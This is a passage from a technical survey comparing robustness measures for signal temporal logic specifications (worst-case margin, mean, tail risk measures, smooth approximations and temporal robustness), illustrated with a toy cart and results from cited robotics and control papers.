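Taking the minimum lets engineers check requirements one at a time and combine the results, because the worst-case margin of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two separate worst-case margins. Means don't combine this way. Suppose a policy has two equally likely runs, φ has margins 3 and 1 on them, and ψ has margins 1 and 3. Each requirement has a mean margin of 2, but "φ and ψ" has a mean margin of 1, because its margin is 1 on both runs. Separate satisfaction probabilities give only a range for the probability that both requirements hold. If each holds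 with probability 0.99, the probability that both hold is between 0.98 and 0.99.

Another argument for the minimum is that it depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. This helps when an engineer knows the range of a starting position or a disturbance but not how often each value occurs. Lindemann and colleagues, for example, draw a simulated car's starting position uniformly from up to a metre on either side of its path. A different distribution over the same range could change every mean and quantile they report, but it would not change the minimum as long as the same runs remained possible.

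However, someone still has to decide what counts as possible, and the minimum can be very sensitive to that decision. If the careful cart may also start at x = 4, the same four moves take it into the wall. Its minimum then drops from 0.5 to −0.5, while the mean hardly changes if that start is rare.

Finally, the minimum gives one number to compare with a bound on a disturbance's effect. If a disturbance lowers each run's margin by at most Δ, it also lowers the worst-case margin by at most Δ. A policy whose worst-case margin exceeds Δ therefore still satisfies the specification in every run.

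Other measures share part of this advantage. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) compare a system with a perturbed version whose trajectories differ by at most Δ at every step. They prove that the risk rises by at most Δ for any risk measure that never falls when costs rise and that increases by a constant when that constant is added to every cost. The mean, VaR and CVaR all have both properties.

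The measures differ in what they guarantee after a disturbance lowers each run's margin by up to Δ. If Δ is 0.4 and the minimum was 0.5, all runs still satisfy the specification. If the 5% quantile was 0.5, at least 95% of runs do. The satisfaction probability alone gives no such guarantee. The careful cart satisfies its specification with probability 1, but a disturbance that lowers every margin by 0.6 would reduce that probability to 0.

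The Δ in this theorem measures the difference between two complete controlled systems, so it includes the controller's reactions to the disturbance. This is more realistic than shifting a fixed run, but it makes Δ harder to find. One method in the paper bounds Δ using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change, but this bound grows with every time step. If the controlled system is stable in a suitable sense, a single constant bound holds for all time steps.

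### A reversed ranking

The mean and the minimum can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a reckless cart stands still in 99% of episodes and drives at full speed in the other 1%. It chooses at random at the start of each episode and stores the choice, which adds one bit to the state. Standing still has margin 4.5, and driving with moves 2, 2, 2, 2 has margin −2.5.

| Policy | Minimum | Mean | Satisfaction probability | 5% quantile | Mean of the worst 5% |
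|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reckless | −2.5 | 4.43 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

The reckless cart crashes in one episode out of a hundred and the careful cart never does, yet the reckless cart's mean is almost nine times as high because its large margins while standing still outweigh the crashes. But stopping five metres from the wall in one episode does not repair the damage from a crash in another.

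Both tail measures also rank the reckless cart higher at the 5% level. If the tail contains a fraction p ≥ 0.01 of runs, the reckless cart's tail mean is 4.5 − 0.07/p, which falls below 0.5 only when p < 0.0175. A tail measure guards against rare failures only if its tail is narrow enough for those failures to dominate it.

### What a high mean implies about satisfaction

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) work out what a mean can guarantee. A temporal behavior tree combines STL formulas with operators for sequences, parallel tasks and fallbacks. The tree has its own margin, which they turn into a training reward. A run's total reward is a score U, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. U is the scaled and discounted final margin, plus a penalty of zero or less for safety violations during the run.

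U is never positive when a run violates the specification. Let U\* be the highest score that any feasible run can reach, and assume it is positive and finite. Violating runs then contribute at most zero to the mean of U, and satisfying runs contribute at most U\* each. So E[U] is at most U\* times the satisfaction probability, which gives

satisfaction probability ≥ E[U] / U\*

The same argument works for the plain margin. The cart's margin can be at most 4.5, so the reckless cart, with a mean margin of 4.43, satisfies its specification with probability at least 4.43/4.5, or about 98%. The true probability is 99%. For the careful cart, the bound is only 0.5/4.5, or about 11%, although the true probability is 100%. A mean near the highest possible margin is strong evidence that the policy usually satisfies its specification, but a low mean is weak evidence either way.

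A positive mean margin alone is weak evidence that a policy is safe. A cart that stands still in 40% of episodes and drives at full speed in the other 60% has a mean margin of 0.3, yet it crashes in more than half of its episodes.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also show that every policy that maximises the expected reward satisfies the specification with probability 1 if the environment is deterministic, the set of actions is finite, and almost every starting state allows some run with a positive score. The cart meets these conditions, and the policy with the highest mean margin, which stands still in every episode, is safe. The two policies in the reversed ranking fall short of this optimum, as learned policies usually do.

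In a random environment, even the policy with the highest mean robustness can be unsafe. According to the paper, a policy that has large margins in most runs but violates the specification in some can have a higher mean than one that always satisfies it by a small margin.

This is at odds with a proposition in the 2015 paper on robust satisfaction, which concerns formulas of the form "eventually ψ". It states that the policy with the highest expected margin also has the highest satisfaction probability, under three assumptions:

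- Each state, including its stored history, determines whether ψ holds.
- The margins are bounded.
- States closer to the set where ψ holds, or deeper inside it, tend to have higher margins.

These assumptions aren't sufficient. Suppose a robot can step left into a small goal region, which always works and gives margin 0.1. It can also try to go right, to the centre of a large goal region. This works half the time and gives margin 10, but otherwise the robot gets stuck outside both regions, with margin −0.5. Going right has the higher mean margin, 4.75 against 0.1, but succeeds only half as often. The proof fails because it varies the satisfaction probability while holding the margins of successful runs fixed, but a change of policy can change both.

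The mean margin and the satisfaction probability rank policies the same way if all policies share the same average margin a in successful runs and −b in failed ones, with a and b positive. A policy with satisfaction probability p then has mean margin pa − (1 − p)b, which increases with p.

### Why learners often do better with margins

Even if satisfaction probability is the goal, it can be a poor training signal. In the 2015 paper, a simulated robot had to visit a blue and a green region every four time units. After 1,200 training episodes, the learner that maximised satisfaction probability never satisfied the specification in testing, and its mean margin was −0.64. The learner that maximised the expected margin satisfied it in every test run, with a mean margin of 0.11. On an easier task, both learners always succeeded.

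The paper's explanation is that the margin gives partial credit. A run that almost completes the cycle earns nothing under the probability objective, so the learner searches more or less at random until it happens to succeed. With the margin, the learner can tell which failures were close. With unlimited training, a learner that truly maximised satisfaction probability would satisfy the specification at least as often as one trained on the margin.

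Aksaray and colleagues found a smaller gap on a similar task. After 2,000 training episodes, their probability learner satisfied the specification in 73.2% of test runs and their margin learner in 93.6%. This is limited evidence about the mean, because the margin learner was trained on a different objective. Its training method, Q-learning, needs a reward at each step that can be summed over the run. For an "always" formula, the reward is −exp(−βm), where m is the margin of the recent history and β is 50. The paper treats the expected sum of these rewards as interchangeable with the expected value of a smoothed minimum, because a logarithm converts one into the other within a single run. But the average of a logarithm generally differs from the logarithm of the average, so a policy that maximizes one objective may not maximize the other.

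The exponential gives much more weight to low margins. A step with margin −0.5 adds a penalty of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, while a step with margin 0.5 adds almost none. On the cart, the careful policy scores far above the reckless one under this reward, as it does under the minimum but not under the mean. The 93.6% figure therefore supports training on margins, but it isn't clear evidence for training on their mean.

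### Tail measures in driving tests

Lindemann and colleagues tested four neural-network controllers that steer a simulated car through a double left turn. The two best had access to the car's full state. One imitated an expert controller. The other used a control barrier function, a learned function that the controller is designed to keep positive so that the car stays safe. Each controller drove 1,000 runs with random starts and noisy steering. The specification required the car to stay within 2.25 metres of its path at all times.

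| Measure of the margin (metres) | Imitation controller | Barrier controller |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.248 | 0.375 |
| 15% quantile | 0.168 | −0.135 |
| 5% quantile | −0.462 | −1.125 |
| Share of runs that satisfy the specification | 97.5% | 86.3% |

The first three rows are lower confidence bounds, with the paper's signs reversed. The barrier controller has the higher mean but fails more than five times as often, so Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation controller. The ranking reverses as it did for the cart, this time in a realistic simulation, although the confidence intervals for the two means overlap. The barrier controller's failures came early in the runs, and the controller succeeded every time when the specification ignored the first 10 seconds.

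Another specification required the car to start steering back soon after it drifted too far to one side. Both controllers satisfied it in all 1,000 runs, so the satisfaction rate couldn't distinguish them. The imitation controller had the better 15% quantile (0.58 against 0.47) but the worse 5% quantile (0.13 against 0.32). An engineer who compares controllers by VaR should therefore choose the level before seeing the results.

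CVaR was less useful with this much data. Lindemann and colleagues cut off all margins below −1.25, so the imitation controller's CVaR, its mean margin over the worst 15% of runs, could not be lower than that. Their lower bound on it was −1.436, which gives no information, and they dropped CVaR from the rest of the comparison.

Later in 2022, Cleaveland and colleagues asked whether tail measures from a simple simulation predict performance in a more realistic one. They used reinforcement learning to train six neural networks to steer a small racing car around a hallway corner. The car sensed the walls with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The networks trained on a clean LiDAR model with a little noise. The tests used that model and two others, one in which five of the 21 beams gave false readings and one that a neural network had learned from real LiDAR data. Each controller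 drove 50,000 runs with each model. The table gives lower confidence bounds on the 10% quantile of the margin, again with the signs reversed.

| Controller | Clean LiDAR | Five false beams | Learned from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | −0.111 | −0.122 |
| 2 | 0.059 | −0.084 | −0.085 |
| 3 | 0.037 | −0.165 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.091 | −0.026 | −0.106 |
| 5 | 0.067 | −0.041 | −0.080 |
| 6 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.055 |

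All six controllers looked safe with the clean LiDAR model and unsafe with the others. Their rankings also changed: Controller 1 went from best on the clean model to worst on the model learned from real data, while Controller 6 went from second worst to best. Good tail performance in one simulation therefore did not carry over to a substantially different one.

Which controller ranks best can depend on the quantile level. With five false beams, Controller 4 had the best 10% quantile, but other controllers did better further into the tail. It then ranked only fourth on the learned model. Cleaveland and colleagues take this as a reason to look at the extreme tail.

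They also trained four controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, and here a simplified simulation predicted performance better. The two best controllers in that simulation, over 5,000 runs, were also the two best in a detailed physics simulation, over 300 runs. The third had a reassuring 10% quantile of 6.0 in the detailed simulation, but the bound on the mean of its worst 10% of runs was −8.8. VaR does not measure how bad the runs beyond its cut-off are. However, some of that gap may arise because the bound is conservative with only 300 runs.

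More recent papers still use different measures. Cloete and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of a violation, while Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use a form of expected margin.

### Unbounded noise

A common objection to the minimum is that it may be minus infinity for every controller when noise is unbounded, since Gaussian noise, for example, can push a system arbitrarily far. The minimum can also be minus infinity for policies with full support.

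Even a finite minimum can fail to distinguish between options. Lindemann and colleagues consider six routes for a delivery robot that must avoid two obstacles whose positions follow normal distributions. An obstacle could lie anywhere, including on the robot's path, so all six routes have the same negative worst-case margin. Quantiles do separate them. At the 10% level, three routes are almost tied at about 0.25. At the 2.5% level, one of the three is still at 0.249, while the other two have fallen to about 0.085.

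The usual reply is that real disturbances have physical limits. If an engineer knows those limits, the minimum is finite and informative, but if the limit is only a convenient place to truncate a normal distribution, the minimum depends heavily on where that is. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres acts directly on the careful cart's margin of 0.5. Truncating at three standard deviations gives a minimum of 0.05, and truncating at four gives −0.1.

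Ilyes, Ho and Lahijanian (2022), in *Stochastic Robustness Interval for Motion Planning with Signal Temporal Logic*, propose a measure that works with unbounded noise. Their stochastic robustness measure, StoRM, is a number from 0 to 1. It replaces each predicate's margin with the probability that the predicate holds at that moment, and then combines these probabilities through the formula:

- "Always" takes the lowest value in the time window.
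- "Eventually" takes the highest value in the time window.
- "And" adds the two values and subtracts 1, with a floor of 0. This is the lowest probability that two events can have of happening together.
- "Not" subtracts from 1 an upper bound that the method calculates alongside StoRM.

In one example, a robot must reach a goal within six seconds without entering an obstacle. Its planned path has a StoRM of 0.72, which falls to 0.52 with more noise. If the deadline is four seconds, StoRM is 0 because the robot needs more than five seconds to reach the goal.

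Ilyes and colleagues prove that a StoRM of 1 implies satisfaction with probability 1. Values below 1 are harder to interpret, because StoRM evaluates "always" and "eventually" using each moment's probability separately. If a policy has an independent 10% chance of violating an "always" formula at each of ten steps, StoRM is 0.9 but the satisfaction probability is 35%. If a system has an independent 50% chance of entering its goal at each of ten steps, StoRM for "eventually" is 0.5 but the satisfaction probability is 99.9%. StoRM also has no physical units, so we can't compare it with a disturbance in metres.

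### One rare event decides the score

The minimum ignores how often the worst run happens, so it can rank policies absurdly. A cart that plays the moves 2, 1, 2, 0 in every episode always hits the wall, yet it has the same minimum as the cart that makes this mistake in 1% of episodes, and a better minimum than the reckless cart.

Cleaveland and colleagues found a related problem with extreme values when comparing racing-car controllers. For each controller, they ran 5,000 pairs of simulations from the same starting conditions, one with five false beams and one with the learned LiDAR model, and used the differences between the paired trajectories to bound the controller's risk on the learned model. When they used the largest difference, controller 1 had the best bound, although it had the worst 10% quantile on that model. When they used VaR or CVaR of the differences, controllers 5 and 6 correctly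 ranked as the two best. The theorem behind these tighter bounds requires that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. This is always true of CVaR but not of VaR, so only the CVaR bounds are proven. The experiment concerns the largest difference between trajectories rather than the lowest margin, but it shows how one extreme value can hide differences between controllers.

Rare events are not negligible when a system runs often enough. Their probabilities are also often the least reliable numbers in a model, and the minimum doesn't use them.

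These replies justify rejecting a policy because of a rare violation, but not treating all rejected policies as equally bad or ranking them by their single worst run. The satisfaction probability and the mean of a narrow tail are more useful for comparing rejected policies.

### The price of caution

Maximising the minimum can also produce a policy that does nothing. The cart gets its highest possible worst-case margin, 4.5, by never moving. Maximising the mean has the same problem here, because the specification only contains things the cart must avoid.

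A better specification would include the task. If the cart must also get within 1.5 metres of the wall, we can add "and eventually[0,3] x ≤ 1.5". Standing still then has a margin of −3.5, while the careful cart's margin remains 0.5.

Taking the minimum still has a drawback in a random environment. Suppose one policy always has margin 0.5, and another has margin 4.5 in 99.9% of runs and 0.4 in the rest. Both always satisfy the specification, but the first ranks higher by minimum margin because of a difference of 0.1 in one run out of a thousand. The designer can avoid this by using the minimum as a constraint, choosing the policy with the best average performance among those whose worst-case margin stays above a level that covers the expected disturbance.

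### Which measure suits which purpose

The minimum is the best choice when a single violation is unacceptable and the disturbances have known limits. It also suits systems where nobody can assign credible probabilities to the starting states or disturbances.

When regulations or contracts allow a certain failure rate, the satisfaction probability can be used directly to check whether a policy complies. It works best when all violations are about equally serious, because it counts a scrape the same as a high-speed collision.

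Tail measures are usually more informative than the minimum for comparing controllers under unbounded noise. VaR needs less data than CVaR, but CVaR is better when the severity of the worst runs matters and there are enough runs to estimate it. StoRM suits a planner that has a Gaussian model of the robot and needs to score many candidate paths without simulating each one repeatedly.

The expected margin is most useful during training because it rewards partial progress. It makes sense as a final score only when a large margin in one run compensates for a violation in another, which is rarely true of safety.

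## How much does the number depend on how the specification is written?

The requirement determines the sign of a worst-case margin, but its size also depends on how the designer writes the requirement. The cart's positions and moves are whole numbers, so "x − a > 0.5" and "x − a > 0.1" rule out the same moves. The careful cart, with moves 2, 1, 1, 0, has a worst-case margin of 0.5 under the first version and 0.9 under the second.

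The effect can be much larger. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) considers signals that typically stay between −3 and 3. For such signals, the predicates x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10⁷ are both false, but their margins differ by a factor of about a million.

### Units

A predicate function usually compares a measured quantity with a threshold, so the margin has the units of that quantity. This causes no problem when every predicate is a distance. But suppose two carts must keep a minimum distance from the wall and obey a speed limit. The table shows how much slack each cart has at its worst moment.

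| | Distance slack | Speed slack | Margin with speed in km/h | Margin with speed in m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 1 m | 3 km/h (0.83 m/s) | 1 (set by distance) | 0.83 (set by speed) |
| Cart B | 2.5 m | 2 km/h (0.56 m/s) | 2 (set by speed) | 0.56 (set by speed) |

"And" takes the smaller number, whatever its units. Changing the speed unit from km/h to m/s therefore moves Cart A above Cart B in the ranking, although neither cart has changed. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formula with mixed units compares incompatible quantities, so its margin has no direct physical meaning.

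Changing units has a limited effect on the margin. It multiplies each predicate function by a positive constant. If all these constants lie between c and C, a positive margin changes by a factor between c and C, because minimums and maximums don't amplify the change. The sign stays the same, and so does the ranking of two positive margins if one is more than C/c times the other. Switching from km/h to m/s divides the speed predicate by 3.6 and leaves the distance predicate unchanged, so the carts could swap ranks only because their margins were within a factor of 3.6 of each other.

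### Normalising by range

Chalupa and colleagues suggest using each quantity's known operating bounds to make it dimensionless. If the track is 5 metres long and the top speed is 18 km/h, Cart A's slacks become 0.2 and 0.17, and Cart B's become 0.5 and 0.11. Cart A now ranks higher in any units. Its margin of 0.17 means that it still meets both requirements if its distance and speed each change by less than a sixth of their range.

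But the range is still a choice. With a top speed of 7.2 km/h, the margins would be 0.2 for Cart A and 0.28 for Cart B, which would reverse the ranking again.

Scaling all predicates by the same range doesn't solve the problem. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example with one predicate for speed and another for engine revolutions. The smallest interval containing both predicates' values is [−2700, 2100]. A speed margin of 45 becomes 45/2100, or about 0.02, which looks close to a violation although the speed is far from its limit. The paper instead computes a separate effective range for each part of the formula.

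Another common method applies the function tanh, which maps every real number to a number between −1 and 1, to each predicate value. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) does this because a speed of 60 mph and an angle of 1.6° produce margins on very different scales. Applying tanh keeps extreme values from dominating a sum or an average. But because tanh is increasing and tanh(−h) = −tanh(h), applying it to every predicate only changes the formula's margin from ρ to tanh(ρ). The same predicate still sets the margin, and policies keep the same worst-case ranking.

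### Normalising by Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. Dividing a predicate function by L gives a function whose output changes by no more than the distance its input moves. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a formula's margin is Lipschitz if its predicate functions are. The normalised margin, which is computed from the divided functions, therefore gives the same guarantee against disturbances as a margin built from signed distances.

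For linear predicates, the method divides the margin by the size of the coefficients, as *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) does for an extension of STL that can store past values. "10x > 5" and "x > 0.5" then give the same margin.

The constant depends on how one measures distance. For the cart's h = x − a − 0.5, it is 1 if distance is the sum of the changes in x and a, √2 if it is straight-line distance, and 2 if it is the larger of the two changes. The careful cart's margin is then 0.5, 0.35 or 0.25 respectively. Changing every position and every move by 0.3 metres was enough to violate the specification because 0.3 exceeds the last of these margins.

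For a curved function, normalising by a single Lipschitz constant can greatly underestimate the distance to violation. On the cart's track, "x² > 0.25" is equivalent to "x > 0.5", and x² has Lipschitz constant 10 between 0 and 5. At x = 1 the normalised value is 0.75/10 = 0.075, although the cart is 0.5 metres from violating the predicate.

Lipschitz normalisation makes margins comparable as sizes of disturbance. If some signals are in metres and others in km/h, someone still has to decide how many km/h count as much as one metre. One way is to scale the signals by their operating ranges first.

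### Shadowing

Even with sensible units, the margin of an "and" or an "always" depends only on its worst term. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. For example, an "and" with terms 1, 1, 1 has the same margin as one with terms 1, 10, 10.

The careful cart's values of h are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Because the last two are tied, raising only one of them leaves the margin at 0.5, so the margin doesn't reflect the learner's progress. Another cart makes the moves 0, 0, 2, 2 and has values 4.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Its margin is also 0.5, although it stays further from the wall for most of the run.

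The equal scores are reasonable for a safety claim, because half a metre at the wrong moment is enough to make either cart violate its specification. Shadowing is mainly a problem for training, where a score that responds to partial progress is more useful.

Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no continuous replacement for the minimum in scoring "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent. Idempotent means that equal terms of value ρ give the score ρ. Suppose one of two terms is zero and the other is positive. Soundness means that the score changes sign when the first term does, so by continuity the score must be zero however large the other term is. The same holds with the terms swapped, so the score has zero slope in each term where both are zero. If the score were smooth there, raising both terms to a tiny ε would change it by much less than ε, but idempotence requires it to rise to ε.

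### Averages that keep the sign

Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness keeps soundness and gives up smoothness at the boundary between satisfaction and violation. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first scale all values to between −1 and 1. For an "and" with m terms η₁, …, ηₘ, the score is

((1 + η₁) × … × (1 + ηₘ))^(1/m) − 1, if every term is positive

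(min(η₁, 0) + … + min(ηₘ, 0)) / m, otherwise

"Always" applies the same rule to the time steps in its window. "Or" and "eventually" reverse the rule. If any term is positive, the score is the average of the positive parts. Otherwise, the score is a geometric mean, with a value that is zero or negative.

Dividing the cart's values by 5 metres puts them in the required range.

| Moves | Scaled values of h | Minimum | AGM |
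|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| 2, 1, 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

AGM distinguishes the two safe runs, and it gives the last run a lower score than the third because the last run spends two steps in violation. But the size of the score no longer guarantees a tolerance. A score of 0.56 corresponds to 2.8 metres on this scale, yet the run with that score is only half a metre from a violation at its last step.

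Evidence on whether AGM helps algorithms find good behaviour is mixed. Varnai and Dimarogonas trained a simulated robot to visit two regions every four seconds, with 25 training runs per setting. Without extra guidance, the learner found a feasible solution in 84% of runs with the standard margin and 48% with AGM. With weak guidance, it did so in 100% and 28% of runs, respectively. Their own measure, a weighted mean that keeps the sign and favours the lowest terms, succeeded in 60% of runs without guidance and 100% with weak guidance. It also reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than the standard margin.

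Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, found the opposite with a planner that builds a tree of possible paths. On a task with two regions and an obstacle, the search stalled at a score of about −0.35 with the standard margin but found satisfying paths with AGM. The best measure therefore seems to depend on the algorithm that uses it.

### Soft minimums

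The usual smooth replacement for the minimum of m terms is the log-sum-exp formula

softmin(ρ₁, …, ρₘ) = −(1/β) log(e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₘ))

A larger β brings the smooth approximation closer to the true minimum but makes it less smooth. The approximation is never above the minimum and is at most (log m)/β below it. The error is largest when all m terms are equal. For four terms and β = 10, the bound is 0.14. The careful cart gets 0.43 instead of 0.5 because two of its four terms are tied for the smallest value.

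The matching soft maximum has an error of the same size in the opposite direction, as *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also notes. This error breaks soundness. If an "eventually" formula has the value −0.05 at all four steps, the run violates it, but the soft maximum is −0.05 + 0.14 = 0.09. The soft minimum can give a negative score to a run that satisfies an "always" formula.

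The error also grows with the number of time steps. With 1,000 steps and β = 10, it can reach 0.69, which is more than the careful cart's margin. Nested operators can add more error.

### A smooth lower bound

In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) designed a smooth measure that never exceeds the exact margin. A positive value therefore implies that the specification is satisfied, but a negative value doesn't imply a violation. They call this soundness.

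Their minimum assigns each term a weight p, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and is defined as

min over p of (p₁ρ₁ + … + pₘρₘ + (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₘ²)) − γ/2

The weighted average pulls weight towards the lowest terms, and the squared weights spread it over several terms. The result is at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m) below the true minimum, so the error stays under γ/2 for any number of steps. Terms far enough above the minimum get a weight of exactly zero. With γ = 0.2, the careful cart's two lowest terms each get weight ½ and the score is 0.45.

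In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had to stay out of a red disk until it reached a green one. Damera and colleagues scored two runs, one that cut 0.015 metres into the red disk and one that stayed 0.3 metres clear of it. Their scoring methods included a corrected log-sum-exp, which subtracts the largest possible error from each soft maximum, and a generalised mean, a successor to AGM.

| Measure | Violating run | Safe run |
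|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | −0.015 | 0.300 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.024 | 0.357 |
| Corrected log-sum-exp | −0.076 | 0.258 |
| Generalised mean | −0.0001 | 1.69 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 0.214 |

Plain log-sum-exp gives the violating run a positive score. The generalised mean has the right sign both times but scores a 0.3-metre clearance as 1.69. An optimiser that had to find a low-effort path with a non-negative score found one that cut 0.058 metres into the red disk when it used plain log-sum-exp, and one that stayed 0.087 metres outside when it used sparsemax.

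The zero weights matter when a short violation occurs in a long run. Damera and colleagues simulated a robot arm that briefly entered a forbidden zone and then waited nearby. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the violating steps' share of the log-sum-exp gradient fell from 0.22 to 0.04. With sparsemax that share stayed at 1, so the longer wait didn't weaken the signal to correct the violation.

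Sparsemax is more conservative, however. On the arm's test runs, it was 0.17 below the exact margin, compared with 0.13 for the corrected log-sum-exp, so it can reject plans that narrowly satisfy the specification. It also does not flag a step that is close to becoming critical but still has zero weight.

The bounds are useful for evaluating a policy because they carry over to the worst case. If the smooth score is never above the exact margin and at most B below it on every run, then the lowest smooth score is also never above the worst-case margin and at most B below it. Measures that preserve only the sign of the margin do not give this bound.

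### Rewards that give up soundness

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, argue that a reward doesn't need the right sign, because a learner can reach good behaviour by making its negative rewards less negative, even if a strict specification is impossible to satisfy. They therefore give up soundness but keep smoothness.

Their measure, called SSS, starts from the identity min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|)/2. For n terms, "and" becomes

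(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ × erf(μδ)) / n

where δ is a smooth approximation of the gap between the highest and lowest terms. The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so a wide gap brings a larger penalty than a narrow one. With μ = 0.3, the terms 1, 1, 3 score 1.26, whereas their minimum is 1 and their mean is 1.67.

If all the terms have the same sign, the score has that sign too, but if the signs are mixed, the score can be positive or negative. The cart's run with moves 2, 1, 2, 0 has values 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which give an SSS score of about 0.15 even though the cart hits the wall.

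Singh and Saha trained controllers for six simulated robots and tested each controller in 100 runs. The specification for Hopper, a one-legged robot, requires it to reach a minimum speed within 15 steps while keeping its height and angle within limits. The table compares training on SSS with training on the standard margin. Both are evaluated by the standard margin, averaged over the time steps of a run.

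| Robot | Distance (standard) | Distance (SSS) | Mean margin (standard) | Mean margin (SSS) | Safe runs (standard) | Safe runs (SSS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 541.9 | 7.30 | 12.04 | – | – |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 99 | 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 100 | 99 |
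| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 99 | 100 |

SSS produced the controller that travelled furthest in every case, with almost no loss of safety, but the standard margin fell for Ant, Walker and Humanoid. These results support SSS as a training signal, but not as a measure of how safe the finished policy is. Singh and Saha use the standard semantics for that.

The comparison with other smooth measures is less convincing. Singh and Saha tuned the parameters of SSS on their own benchmarks but took β = 1 for log-sum-exp from earlier work. With that value, the log-sum-exp error over Hopper's 21-step "always" window can reach log 21, or about 3, which is several times the margins in the table. Singh and Saha also report an AGM score below the lowest predicate value, which the published AGM formulas can't produce, so their AGM results may not reflect the original measure.

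The next table shows what each measure's value implies about a run for formulas in general.

| Measure | Positive implies satisfaction | Negative implies violation | Never above the exact margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard minimum and maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes (equal) |
| AGM and generalised mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's weighted mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log-sum-exp | No | No | No |
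| Corrected log-sum-exp | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sparsemax | Yes | No | Yes |
| SSS | No | No | No |

### Margins in time

All these measures concern changes in a signal's values, so a run with a high score can still be one step away from missing its deadline. *Temporal robustness* is the largest time shift under which a run still satisfies its specification. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) defines it for synchronous shifts, which move all signals together, and for asynchronous shifts, which can move each signal by a different amount.

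If the cart stays at x = 1 after the moves 2, 1, 1, 0, its run has unlimited synchronous temporal robustness but zero asynchronous temporal robustness. Delaying or advancing the whole run never violates "always[0,3] h > 0". But if only the record of its moves is one step late, with the first move repeated to fill the gap, the positions 5, 3, 2, 1 go with the moves 2, 2, 1, 1, and h is −0.5 at the last step.

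Wang and colleagues apply temporal robustness to learned policies through two objectives. The first is the probability that a run tolerates a delay of at least δ steps. The second is the expected value of the lowest spatial margin over all delays up to δ. Both require the learner to store an extra δ steps of history.

Separate tolerances for space and time can still be too optimistic, because a run that tolerates each disturbance alone may violate its specification when both occur together. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) instead looks for pairs (Δx, Δt) such that the run satisfies its specification under every combination of a spatial error up to Δx and time shifts up to Δt. Spatiotemporal robustness is the set of such pairs in which neither number can increase without reducing the other.

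Suppose the cart must get within 2.5 metres of the wall by step 4, and its positions are 5, 3, 2, 1, 1.

| Delay | Positions at steps 0 to 4 | Largest tolerable spatial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 m |
| 1 | 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | none: the run already fails |

Taken separately, the run's spatial tolerance is 1.5 metres and its temporal tolerance is two steps, but the run can't withstand both together. Its spatiotemporal robustness consists of the pairs (1.5 m, 1 step) and (0.5 m, 2 steps).

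Computing this set exactly is hard for general formulas, so Schön and Lindemann calculate a set of tolerable pairs for each predicate and combine these sets through the formula. They take the intersection for "and" and "always", and the union for "or" and "eventually". The result may leave out some tolerable pairs but never includes an intolerable one. The same idea extends to a policy by keeping only the pairs that are tolerable for all its possible runs.

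One test of the method used a simulated F-16 flight in which the jet had to avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threat corridor by a deadline, and climb within a set period. The climb requirement limited how much spatial error the flight could tolerate for time shifts of fewer than 30 steps, and the threat corridor requirement limited it for longer shifts. A spatial margin would have identified only the climb as critical.

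### Comparing two policies

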